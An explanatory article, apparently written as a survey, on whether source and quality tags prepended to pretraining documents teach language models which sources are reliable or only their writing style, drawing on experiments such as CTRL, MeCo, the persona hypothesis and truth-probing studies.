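# Do Source and Quality Tags in Pretraining Teach a Language Model Reliability or Only Style?

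## What are provenance and quality tags, and what could a model learn from them?

A provenance tag is a marker on a document in a language model's training data that records where the document came from, such as the web domain en.wikipedia.org. A quality tag records how highly a scorer, usually another program, rated the text. Developers attach these tags because language models learn from sources as different as encyclopedias, textbooks, product reviews and anonymous message boards, and the usual way of training doesn't label which text came from which source. A model trained with the tags writes differently when a user puts one in front of a request. It is less clear whether the model has learned that text from an encyclopedia tends to be accurate, or only what an encyclopedia sounds like.

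### Pretraining with and without tags

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of building a language model. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a document, the model uses the tokens so far to estimate the probability of each possible next token. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over billions or trillions of tokens, this teaches the model grammar, facts and much else. Later phases, together called post-training, turn the model into an assistant that answers questions.

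For a document x made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model's probability for the whole document is the product of its probabilities for the single tokens:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this product, which is called the loss. The formula has no term for truth, so a false sentence in the training data counts as much as a true one. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) give the example of web pages about Tim Cook. Some are jokes ("Tim doesn't cook anymore") and others are biographies that name him as chief executive of Apple, but standard pretraining treats them all as the same kind of sample.

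A tag alters the formula in one place. If the document carries a tag c, every factor in the product also depends on c, and the model learns p(x | c), the probability of a text given its tag. Researchers call this metadata conditioning: pretraining with information about each document placed in front of it. A tag that a user can supply again later, to steer what the finished model writes, is a control token. Here is one short document in four forms:

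| Form | What the training data contain |
|---|---|
| Untagged | Water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain, because the air pressure there is lower. |
| Web domain | URL: en.wikipedia.org (then a blank line) Water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain, because … |
| Good/bad token | (a special symbol meaning "good") Water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain, because … |
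| Written critique | Accurate and concise, but gives no figures and does not explain why pressure matters. Water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain, because … |

The web-domain row follows the template of Gao and colleagues. The good/bad format comes from *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023). Their scorer assigns a number to each sentence, or to each line of code. A sentence that scores at or above a threshold gets the "good" symbol, and any other sentence gets the "bad" one, so a single document can switch between the two many times. In this method, called conditional training, the model trains on all the text, with each piece tagged according to its score. It worked substantially better with a symbol for each sentence than with one for the whole document.

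*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques. A second language model, the judge, marks each document from 1 to 5 on writing style, expertise, educational value, density and accuracy of facts, and efficiency, then adds an overall mark and a comment of one or two sentences. Either the comment or a label goes in front of the document. The label condenses the overall mark into one of five steps, from [low] to [high]. The critique in the table is invented, but it closely resembles real ones. The judge wrote this about a worked algebra exercise: "Strong educational value and accuracy offset minor polish and precision issues."

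### Where the tag stands, and whether the model must predict it

All of these methods put the tag first. The model predicts from left to right, so a tag can inform the prediction of the whole text only if it comes before it. When the tag comes at the end, the model has to predict the source or grade from the text. *Beyond URLs* (2025), which covers both positions, reports that among tags placed first, web addresses and finely graded quality scores speed up training, while coarse labels make no noticeable difference.

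Developers also have to decide whether the tag itself counts toward the loss. With M for the tag and x for the document, the log-probability of the two together splits into two terms:

log p(M, x) = log p(M) + log p(x | M)

The first term measures how well the model predicts the tag, and the second how well it predicts the document given the tag. A developer can drop log p(M) by masking the tag, which means leaving it in the context but computing no loss on it. Gao and colleagues mask the tag because including it in the loss gave slightly worse results in early trials. Korbak and colleagues include it in the loss, as do Cui and colleagues during pretraining.

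Whether the model is trained to predict a tag or only to condition on it matters little for reliability. A tag at the head of a document precedes all of the text, so predicting it can teach the model only how common each tag is. The model learns how tags relate to text from log p(x | M), which both designs share. Good/bad symbols in the middle of a document are an exception, because the model predicts from the preceding sentences whether the next one will be good or bad.

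After training, a user can put a chosen tag before the prompt, which is called conditional inference. Korbak and colleagues start generation after the "good" symbol and set the probability of the "bad" symbol to zero so that the model cannot switch partway through. Gao and colleagues prepend web domains, including nonexistent ones such as factquizmaster.com for a test of factual knowledge. In the critique method, the user supplies either the label [high] or a critique describing the kind of answer they want.

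A model trained only on tagged text does badly without a tag. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, such a model averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks when tested without tags, compared with 55.7 for a standard model. They fixed this with a cooldown, in which the final 10 percent of pretraining uses no tags. This raised the untagged score to 56.7, one point above the standard model's. Korbak and colleagues dealt with the same problem by leaving a random 1 percent of sentences without a symbol.

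### From control codes to Step 3.5 Flash

The idea of steering a general language model with tags in its training data goes back to *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019). The model, also called CTRL, had 1.63 billion parameters and was trained on 140 gigabytes of text. Every training sequence began with a "control code" for its source, such as Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg's books, Amazon reviews or one of 45 Reddit forums. The code controlled what kind of text the model wrote. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream and a spider when the code was for a horror forum, and a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0 when the code was for reviews.

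Part of CTRL's training data carried full web addresses, which gave finer control over what the model wrote. Keskar and colleagues made up CNN addresses containing a date and the words "us-president-meets-british-pm". With the year 2014, the model wrote about Barack Obama and David Cameron, and with 2018, about Donald Trump and Theresa May. With September 2007, it wrote a news report from London, complete with quotations, in which George W. Bush met Prime Minister Tony Blair, who had left office that June. The text looked like a CNN report and named the right American president, but it had the wrong prime minister and the meeting was made up. One sample is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a source tag can reproduce a source's style without its reliability.

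Researchers next used good/bad tokens, in 2023, in small models of 124 million parameters. In 2025, researchers returned to web addresses as a way to make pretraining itself more efficient, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. In 2026, researchers used critiques in models of 7.5 to 12 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues recount that others tagged documents with their dates or languages over the same period.

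By February 2026 the practice had reached a much larger model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report by the developer StepFun, describes a model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active per token, pretrained on about 17.6 trillion tokens. StepFun put a readable string in front of each document, giving its content type (code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, a little over a fifth of pretraining, the model trained on both the string and the document. After that, StepFun kept the string in the context but masked it, which drops log p(M) from the equation above. StepFun hypothesized that the model had by then learned to use the string, so all further training effort could go into the documents.

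The listed contents of the string don't include a quality grade. StepFun sorts its web pages into quality tiers with an ensemble of six scorers, but it uses the tiers to discard the two lowest and sample more from the higher ones. Step 3.5 Flash is therefore an example of provenance tags used at scale, with quality handled by filtering. Its benchmark results are strong, but StepFun's account of the string includes no comparison with a model trained without it, so the string's contribution to those results, if any, is unknown.

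### Style, grouping and reliability

The easiest thing for a model to learn from tags like these is style, meaning the features of a text that can change while the truth of its claims stays the same, such as tone, format and length. The model would also learn topic, since a cooking site is mostly about cooking. Knowing the style and topic makes the next word easier to predict, which is all that the loss rewards. Keskar and colleagues say that most of their control codes specify the overall style of the text.

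They also ran CTRL in reverse. By Bayes' rule, a model that has learned p(x | c) can rank the sources of a given text:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) × p(c)

When every source starts out equally probable, the ranking shows which tag makes the text most likely. The top three sources for "Global warming is a lie." were Reddit forums: one for unpopular opinions, one for conspiracy theories and r/science. The top three for "Global warming is a real phenomenon." also included r/science. Removing the full stop from the first sentence changed its list. Keskar and colleagues concluded that the model has no notion of whether a statement is true, and warned against reading the ranking as a measure of veracity. That conclusion is reasonable as a description of the ranking. A forum that discusses climate science will contain both sentences, one of them perhaps only as a claim to refute, so a model with a good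 sense of the forum's accuracy might produce a similar list.

Tags also show which documents belong together. Pages from one site tend to share authors, subjects and conventions, and a common tag links them even if the tag itself is meaningless. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain with a random string, the model did just as well on the benchmarks as with the real names. So the gain from pretraining with web addresses does not depend on the model recognizing the word "wikipedia". What the model learns about each group is less clear. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may come to favor documents from useful groups, or that it may merely organize the corpus better, with no knowledge of how good any group is. The random-string result is consistent with both explanations, because a model can learn to associate quality with a meaningless label just as it can with a name.

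Reliability is how often the claims in a source, or in a model's answers, are true. Unlike tone, it cannot be judged from a document's wording alone. It also differs from honesty, which means saying what one believes and admitting what one does not know, because an honest speaker can still be wrong.

How much a quality tag could teach about reliability depends on what its scorer measures. Korbak and colleagues scored text for toxicity, personal information and compliance with a style guide for the Python programming language, and a false sentence can score well on all three. The judge used by Cui and colleagues does consider accuracy, but its overall mark combines accuracy with polish and conciseness. For example, the algebra problem quoted earlier had lost its denominator, so the text could only give the answer under different guesses. The judge still gave it 5 for facts, 5 for educational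 value and 4 overall. A model that learned this judge's standards perfectly would learn to rate tidy explanations at least as highly as correct ones.

### Two kinds of transfer, and a test for reliability

If a model learns about reliability from tags, this can show up in two ways. In output transfer, supplying a tag at inference makes the model's answers more accurate. In learning transfer, a tag on a training document changes how far the model accepts the document's content as true, which later affects its answers to untagged questions. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) call this acceptance "internalizing" in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. In their example, a model has internalized the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" to the extent that it sends a visitor looking for the tower to Rome.

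Evidence of output transfer is not evidence of learning transfer, or vice versa, because a model could have either one alone. A model would have only output transfer if it had absorbed facts equally well from every source, and had also learned that people on a certain message board often get things wrong. Under the board's tag it would imitate their mistakes, and under an encyclopedia's tag it would give the better answer it already had. Another model might store a dependable source's statements more firmly than a poor one's, yet answer a given question the same way whatever tag comes before it.

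For both kinds of tag, reliability has transferred only if accuracy changes while style, topic and answer format stay fixed. Each of these three can change a benchmark score by itself. The name of a trivia site makes trivia vocabulary more likely. The name of a quiz site makes a short answer more likely right after a question, and a formal tone may happen to match the wording of the correct option.

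One result from Gao and colleagues fails this test. They gave a 1.6-billion-parameter model questions without worked examples, preceded by one of two real domains: www.factmonster.com, a trivia site, or boards.4chan.org, an anonymous image board known for offensive content. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 60.9 with the trivia site's domain, 53.6 with the image board's and 54.7 with no tag. The two sites very likely differ in reliability, but they also differ in subject and tone, and a trivia site contains far more text in which a question is followed directly by its answer, as the benchmark requires. Reliability may account for some of the 7.3-point difference, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect.

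An experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues found learning transfer, in which a tag's record in earlier training affects how well a model learns from new text with that tag. They further trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on artificial data in two stages. The data gave famous people meaningless aliases, and "definitions" stated which alias stood for whom (xyz for Cleopatra, say). Every definition opened with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. The first stage also included questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions under one tag always agreed with those answers, and definitions under the other never did. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases under the same two tags, with no questions, and all the definitions were correct. When tested on the new aliases, the model answered more accurately about those whose definitions carried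 the tag that had been reliable in the first stage.

Only that record could distinguish the two tags, because the definitions had the same form and kind of content, the test questions were alike, and the researchers drew new random strings for each of 20 runs. "Reliable" here means agreeing with the rest of the training data.

This is still a narrow pass, because the differences are small, the data are a toy, and the experiment introduced the tags in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), whereas Step 3.5 Flash had them in pretraining. As a control, some of the new definitions carried a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on these than on the definitions with the reliable tag, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain. On those questions, at least, the experiment supports a penalty for the source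 with a bad record more firmly than a bonus for the source with a good one.

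## Why would predicting text teach a model which sources are reliable?

The training loss has no term for truth, so a language model will learn how reliable a source is only if this helps it predict the source's words, which it often does. For example, a document might contain the words "The capital of Australia is". A model can learn from thousands of other documents that the answer is Canberra, and that people who get it wrong usually write Sydney. It should give Canberra almost all of the probability in a source that is nearly always right, and give Sydney a larger share in a careless one. A model that treats both sources alike will have a higher loss, because it will put too little probability on Canberra in the careful source and too much in the careless one.

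### The saving per claim

Let C be the class of source that a document comes from, S the document's style, and T the truth or falsehood of a claim in it. If the model gave probability p to the outcome that occurred, its loss is −ln p, measured in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A correct prediction made with certainty has a loss of zero, and predicting the result of a fair coin toss with probability 1/2 has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

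Suppose that two classes of source are equally common, and that their claims are true 95 percent and 60 percent of the time. Over both classes together, 77.5 percent of claims are true. A model that ignores the source can do no better than give every true version a probability of 0.775, and its average loss per claim is

−0.775 ln 0.775 − 0.225 ln 0.225 = 0.533 nats

A model that uses the source gives the true version a probability of 0.95 in the careful class and 0.60 in the careless one. Its loss is 0.199 nats per claim in the careful class and 0.673 in the careless one, for an average of 0.436. This average is 0.097 nats lower than the loss of a model that ignores the source. The difference is the mutual information I(T; C), the amount by which knowing the class reduces uncertainty about whether the claim is true.

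Using the source lowers the model's loss by the same amount even if there are many ways to be wrong, as long as both classes of source make the same kinds of mistakes. When a mistaken writer might put Sydney, Melbourne or Perth, having to predict which one adds to the loss, but it adds the same amount whether or not the model uses the source.

But the calculation assumes that the model can tell which version of a claim is true, and it can learn that only from other text. Suppose the claim is the founding date of a village that no other document mentions, and only two dates are plausible. The model may have learned that the source is right 95 percent of the time, but it has no idea which date the source will give. Each date gets a probability of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05, which is 0.5, and the same sum for the careless class also comes to 0.5. The loss is 0.693 nats with or without the source.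 Between full knowledge and none, the saving shrinks quickly:

| How often the model can pick out the true version | Loss if it ignores the source | Loss if it uses the source | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.533 | 0.436 | 0.097 |
| 80 percent of the time | 0.638 | 0.613 | 0.025 |
| 50 percent (a guess between two) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

A model that is right four times out of five about the facts thus has only about a quarter of the full incentive to keep track of who is reliable. The pressure to learn reliability comes mostly from subjects that the rest of the training data covers well. (Whether a tag also affects how firmly the model stores the village's date after reading it is a question of learning transfer, and this calculation doesn't settle it.)

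### What a tag adds to the text

The 0.097 nats are the value of using the source, and a model may not need a tag to do that. Encyclopedia entries and forum posts rarely look alike, so the text itself often gives the source away. The chain rule for mutual information separates the two routes:

I(S, T; C) = I(S; C) + I(T; C | S)

The left side is the information that a document's style and the truth of its claim together carry about its class. I(S; C) is the information that style carries on its own, and I(T; C | S) is what truth adds once the style is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so these terms also measure how much the tag helps a model predict style and truth.

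If style already reveals the source, I(T; C | S) is zero. The encyclopedia is still more accurate than the forum, and a model benefits from expecting this, but it can identify the encyclopedia by its style, so the tag can't improve its estimate of whether the next claim is true. If documents from both classes in the example had exactly the same style, I(S; C) would be zero and I(T; C | S) would be the full 0.097 nats for a document with one claim.

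The tag's benefit over a whole document is also limited. For an ideal predictor, one whose probabilities match the data exactly, the gain from the tag is the mutual information between the document and its class. This can never exceed the entropy H(C), the uncertainty about the class before reading anything. With two equally common classes, H(C) is 0.693 nats, however long the document is. In a document with 100 claims, a model that ignored the source throughout would lose 9.7 nats compared with one that used it. An ideal predictor with no tag would recover at least 9 of those nats by inferring the class from the text while reading. Finer tags raise the limit slowly. With a million equally common web domains, it would be 13.8 nats per document.

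Real models infer sources imperfectly, and a tag may free capacity they would otherwise use for that inference, so they can gain more from tags than the ceiling for an ideal predictor. But because a tag carries little information, the formula implies that a large gain would need an explanation of this kind.

If a source tag and a style of writing always occur together in training, we can't tell from the training data which one the model has tied accuracy to. One model might assign higher probability to true claims after the tag en.wikipedia.org, and another might do so in formal prose with dates and references. Both could assign the same probabilities to every training document and so have the same loss, and more data of the same kind would not separate them. They would differ only on text that breaks the pairing, such as a rambling forum post under Wikipedia's tag. The model is also likely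 to learn style sooner, because style affects nearly every word, while truth affects only the few words in which a right claim and a wrong one differ.

### Clusters of truthful sources

A source's record is of little use if the model can apply it only to subjects it has already seen that source discuss. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed a way for a model to generalize to other subjects. They call each source of text an agent and assume that agents form clusters with common traits, called personas, which a model can represent and imitate. No agent is right about everything, so to form a general notion of truth, the model has to connect agents that are right about different things. It could do this through features their texts share, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts.

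The persona hypothesis is that a model infers from the context whether a truthful or an untruthful persona is writing and continues the text to match, and that it can do this only if the truthful agents in the training data share features.

This idea does not separate accuracy from style. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, including traits, values and style, and notes that inferring them can make the speaker's text easier to predict. Later work has also broadened the idea well beyond truthfulness. According to the Persona Selection Model, as summarized in *Story Imprinting* (2026), pretraining teaches a model to simulate many people, fictional characters and AI systems, and post-training selects and refines one of these, the assistant.

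To test the second part of their hypothesis on data whose sources they could control, Joshi and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on equations. Each equation began with the name of the agent that wrote it, which makes the name a provenance tag. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one. Truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80 percent of the time, and untruthful agents at most 20 percent. For example, if an operator's true meaning were addition and its false meaning subtraction, a truthful agent would usually combine 3 and 2 to get 5, and an untruthful agent would usually get 1. The actual operators were more complicated. One of them added the last digit of the first number to the last digit of twice the second.

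There were seven agents, A to G, and four operators. Agents A, B and C wrote equations with all four. D, E, F and G used only three, and the test was what the model would write for them with the fourth. G had been truthful on its three operators, D had been untruthful, and E and F had mixed records.

In one version of the data, A and B were truthful on every operator and C on none, so the truthful agents formed a cluster. The model then gave true answers for G on the fourth operator and false answers for D. In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful on two operators, with little overlap. The model had still seen the true meaning of every operator, but it no longer extended an agent's behavior in a clear pattern. It tended to give false answers for G, apparently because the agent most similar to G had been wrong about the fourth operator. Joshi and colleagues repeated this ten times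 with different operator definitions.

So a model can use a tag's record on some subjects to predict its accuracy on another, provided that other sources that are accurate on the first subjects tend to be accurate on that one too. The model learned which group G belonged to and what that group would answer, which is more than memorizing what each source wrote but less than learning what is true. The researchers chose which of two equally complex meanings to call "true". If they had swapped the labels, the equations would have had the same form, with two agents in one group and one in the other.

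Joshi and colleagues also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to find out what information they contain. They trained one probe to predict the true answer to an equation and another to predict the false answer, using activations from just before the model wrote anything. To keep the task small, each probe predicted only the first digit in which the two answers differed. For D, the untruthful agent, the probe predicted the true answer correctly 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 47.8 percent for a control answer from an unrelated operator. For G, the truthful agent, the probe predicted the false answer correctly 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 23.9 percent for the control.

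The model therefore computed both answers and selected one based on the agent. If large models work the same way, a tag could cause output transfer by changing which answer they select.

### A shared feature in a real model

Joshi and colleagues tested a larger model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to 80 percent of the questions and tested it on the remaining 164. The questions have no facts in common, so the training could not have taught the model the answers in the test. An automated judge rated 39.0 percent of the model's answers truthful before fine-tuning and 74.4 percent after. Fine-tuning on false answers instead lowered the figure to 9.8 percent. When Joshi and colleagues rated the answers themselves, they were stricter than the automated judge, but the share they rated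 truthful still rose from 31.7 to 58.0 percent after training on true answers.

Truthfulness also rose on whole categories of questions that the researchers had left out of training, such as misconceptions. Training on 20 percent of the questions worked about as well as training on 80 percent. Learning from so few questions suggests that fine-tuning drew on something the model already had.

As controls, they fine-tuned on equal amounts of ordinary question-and-answer data, which rarely involve popular misconceptions. The rate of truthful answers was 24.4 percent after training on TriviaQA and 37.8 percent after MS MARCO, no better than before, so practice in answering questions can't account for the improvement.

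These controls don't rule out a simpler explanation. As Joshi and colleagues point out, many TruthfulQA questions have a false premise, and "no" is often the right answer. A model trained on TruthfulQA could learn to deny the premise, which it would not learn from trivia. Results on a second benchmark, with 83 other questions about misconceptions, make this explanation harder to dismiss. Training on truthful answers raised the share of truthful responses there only from 54.2 to 59.4 percent, with margins of error above 10 points, while training on false answers lowered it to 30.7 percent. The experiment gives good evidence that untruthfulness spreads across subjects and benchmarks, and weaker evidence that truthfulness does.

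A probing experiment on Alpaca also points to surface features. A probe given only the model's activations on the question could predict whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 65 percent, better than chance. Because the model had not yet written an answer, Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe was detecting the style of the question or its false premise.

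The experiments by Joshi and colleagues show that there are features by which a model can group truthful agents, but not what those features are. The features may be spurious, meaning that they merely accompany truth in the training data, so the researchers don't conclude that models have robustly learned what truthfulness is. Later work has strengthened the general finding without settling this question. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that when fine-tuning instills a behavioral trait in one domain, the trait's spread to other domains often follows a regular curve across model families.

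### Telling true from false without a difference in style

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) removed the spurious features from the training data. True and false examples have the same vocabulary and form, and none carry a tag. The model can use only the pattern described by what they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. A page that describes the moon landing as a hoax is more likely than most to also describe the Earth as flat, so a model that recognizes the moon claim as false can better predict the rest of the page.

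The evidence that real text has this property comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators labeled each mention of an event by its factuality. About 2.1 percent of the mentions were "certainly false". The chance that two mentions from the same article were both false was 0.09 percent, twice what it would be if false mentions were scattered at random. This supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because labels of this kind record whether the text presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports a canceled summit contains a "false" event, so the clustering of such events doesn't show that errors cluster.

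Each training example in their artificial data has two subjects and two attributes, as in "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Suppose that the model has memorized the facts and that there are A possible attributes. If it has worked out from the first pair whether the example is true, the second attribute costs nothing in a true example and ln A nats in a false one, or (1 − ρ) ln A on average. If it hasn't, it must hedge, and give the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/A every time. As A grows, the difference in loss between these two strategies approaches

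H₂(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

This is 0.693 nats when half of the examples are true, and 0.056 when 99 percent are. It is the saving from the worked example above in the extreme case where one source is always right and the other is right only by luck. Because style carries no information here, all of the benefit comes from the term I(T; C | S).

Even a transformer with a single layer learned to use this signal, and it is simple enough for Ravfogel and colleagues to trace how. The layer retrieves the attribute it has memorized for the first subject and subtracts the attribute that actually appears next to that subject. The result is a short vector when the two match, because they largely cancel, and a longer one when they don't. Normalization then rescales every vector to the same length, which magnifies whatever is left in the short vector, including the retrieved answer for the second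 subject. The model's next prediction is therefore more confident after a true statement than after a false one. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, on the first attribute, a linear boundary between true and false examples exists in this model only with normalization.

They then trained a version with 512 subjects, made 99 percent of the examples true, and let training adjust every part of the network. Within 1,000 batches the model had memorized the facts, and it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even when the first had been false. Its activations abruptly began to separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. Its confidence after a false statement dropped at about the same time.

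This order matches the table of savings, in which recognizing a reliable source has no value until the model can pick out the true version of a claim. The separation took longer to appear when 99.9 percent of the examples were true, and it never appeared when all of them were. A developer who filtered out every false document would therefore also remove the incentive to learn the difference between true and false text.

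Pretrained models show some of the same behavior. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B simple statements about which language a person speaks, each preceded by two true or two false statements of the same kind. The probability of the correct answer was less than a quarter as high after false statements as after true ones, a difference of 1.52 nats. They then took the average difference between the model's activations on true and false statements and added it to the activations during the task. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements. The format was the same throughout, so style can't explain these results.

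They also examined copies of Pythia-6.9B that its developers had saved throughout pretraining, comparing how each copy behaved after true and after false statements. In the last column below, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Training step | Correct completions | Extra uncertainty (entropy) after false statements | Separation of true from false contexts by a probe (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
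| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

The phases overlap here. Uncertainty after false statements began to grow while the model was still learning facts, perhaps because training kept introducing new ones. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalization creates the separation in Pythia, so the mechanism in the one-layer model shows one way the separation can arise, but how it arises in large models is unknown.

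Evidence also suggests that style still affects how well true and false statements separate in large models. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered the wording of true and false statements by adding typos, scrambling the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered set, so failures could not be due to probes having seen only clean text. In ten models from four families, true and false statements became harder to separate as the wording became less like ordinary pretraining text. The type of falsehood matters too. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five kinds of factual truth worked on the other four, but probes trained on sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear, did not work on those five. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked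 on all of them. Large models therefore have a fairly general truth signal, but it depends partly on how a statement is written.

### When reliability is learnable

A model can judge truth only against the rest of its training data, so it can learn which sources are reliable only where that data favors the truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, examined when this happens. The models learned from untagged mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured the probability the models gave the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution exactly 50 percent.

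When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59.0 percent in a model with 86 million parameters, a modest preference for the truth. When the errors all followed one false rule, the share was 48.8 percent, and smaller models showed no preference for the truth either. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, the share fell to about 44 percent when a digit visible in the problem determined which error appeared, even though the correct solution was still more common in the training data than the particular wrong one. Training did produce a preference for the truth over one false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The results still suggest that these models discount errors because the errors are unpredictable, and that they can be as likely to prefer a consistent error as the truth. When consistent errors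 outnumbered correct solutions, making up 60 percent of the total, the model preferred the wrong solution in 72 percent of comparisons.

If the members of a forum each misremember things in their own way, their mistakes will conflict with one another and with most other text, so the model can learn that claims under the forum's tag are often wrong. But if a network of websites repeats the same false story, a tag can help the model learn which sites tell the story without showing that it is false. If the network is large enough, the rest of the data will support its version.

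Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found the same dependence on agreement in *Formality is Favored*, where they fine-tuned a model on conflicting biographies from made-up newspapers. The model came to favor the newspapers whose facts matched most of the other biographies, and had almost no preference when the support was equal. Such preferences affect what a model learns from new text, though *Believe It or Not* (2025) found no strong effect from changing how credible the people and institutions in training documents seemed.

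A model could also learn a website's reputation from text about the site, without comparing any of the site's claims with other text. Newspapers discuss which websites spread rumors, and Joshi and colleagues mention fact-checking sites as a possible source of labels for true and false claims. Consistent with this, *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when documents contradict each other, models tend to favor the one whose source is reputed to be more credible. The facts in that experiment were invented, so the models could not have drawn on earlier knowledge of them. But a reputation can be undeserved, and a model that relies on it will make the same mistakes as the people who wrote about the source.

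Reliability can carry over to new subjects only if accuracy is also correlated across subjects. If sites that are right about medicine were no more likely than others to be right about history, a model could still learn each site's record on each subject, but it would have no basis for predicting a medical site's accuracy the first time the site covered history. It might then copy the most similar source, including its mistakes, as the small transformer did for agent G.

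For the model to connect reliability with the tag itself, some sources must also differ in accuracy while looking alike. Satirical news sites imitate real ones, and fraudulent journals imitate the layout and tone of respectable ones. The web domain then gives information about truth that the opening lines do not, so I(T; C | S) is above zero and a model that relies on style alone predicts the text less well. How common such cases are in a typical web corpus is an empirical question. If they are rare, training does little to push the model beyond style, however much the best and worst sources differ in accuracy.

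No tag can supply a fact that the training data neither contain nor imply. In the experiment by Joshi and colleagues, the unseen operator was new only for agents D to G, since the model had already learned both of its meanings from A, B and C. They note that, under their hypothesis, a model should not be able to extend truthfulness to contexts in which it has never seen a true statement. That would include subjects on which every document repeats the same error. If four dates are equally plausible for the village with the unrecorded founding date, the loss on each is ln 4, or 1.386 nats, under both Wikipedia's tag and a gossip forum's. The tag would still affect the style, so the model might state one of the four in the confident tone of an encyclopedia. An honest answer would be that the date is unknown, but the model learns to give that answer only to the extent that it appears in sources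 with the tag.

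## What does a model gain from seeing each document's web address?

Pretraining with web addresses makes language models slightly better at standard benchmarks, even when the test questions come without an address. The main evidence comes from Gao and colleagues' work on a method called MeCo ("metadata conditioning then cooldown"). They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text, and its average score equaled that of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens. Their follow-up experiments suggest that addresses help the model by indicating which documents belong together. The experiments don't rule out a more complex explanation, that the model learned which sites are accurate and took more from them.

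### Addresses first, then a cooldown

For the first 90 percent of training, each document comes with its domain, which the model isn't trained to predict. The last 10 percent, called the cooldown, uses new documents without addresses. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, keeps falling on the same schedule, so the cooldown is part of the same training run. The standard model has the same design and trains on the same amount of text from the same collection. In the main tests, both models get five worked examples before each question, but no address.

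MeCo averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for the standard model. The standard model also reached 56.7 when trained on 240 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues also tried keeping only the 70 percent of documents that a quality classifier rated highest, which gave an average of 56.0. Classifying a whole corpus takes computing time, whereas web crawls already record each page's address.

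Half of the one-point gain comes from one benchmark, OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science. The score on it rose from 46.0 to 51.2, but this benchmark is noisy, since the standard model's score moved between 43.8 and 50.2 during training. Three of the ten scores fell.

Gao and colleagues ran each setting only once because of the cost. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last tenth of the standard model's training on three different sets of documents, and the average score had a standard deviation of 0.1. The three runs shared the first nine-tenths of their training, so independent runs would probably differ more. The results from other model sizes and text collections provide better support. C4 and RefinedWeb are large web corpora, and DCLM is a more strictly filtered version of RefinedWeb.

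| Model and training text | Ten-task average: standard | Ten-task average: MeCo | TruthfulQA: standard | TruthfulQA: MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, DCLM | 51.5 | 51.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 32.0 | 39.5 |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 53.2 | 54.0 | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 55.7 | 56.7 | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 59.2 | 59.8 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
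| 8 billion, DCLM (80 billion tokens) | 57.8 | 58.4 | 35.2 | 35.0 |

The average is higher with addresses in all six comparisons, which would rarely happen by chance if addresses had no effect. The gain is small, between 0.2 and 1.1 points.

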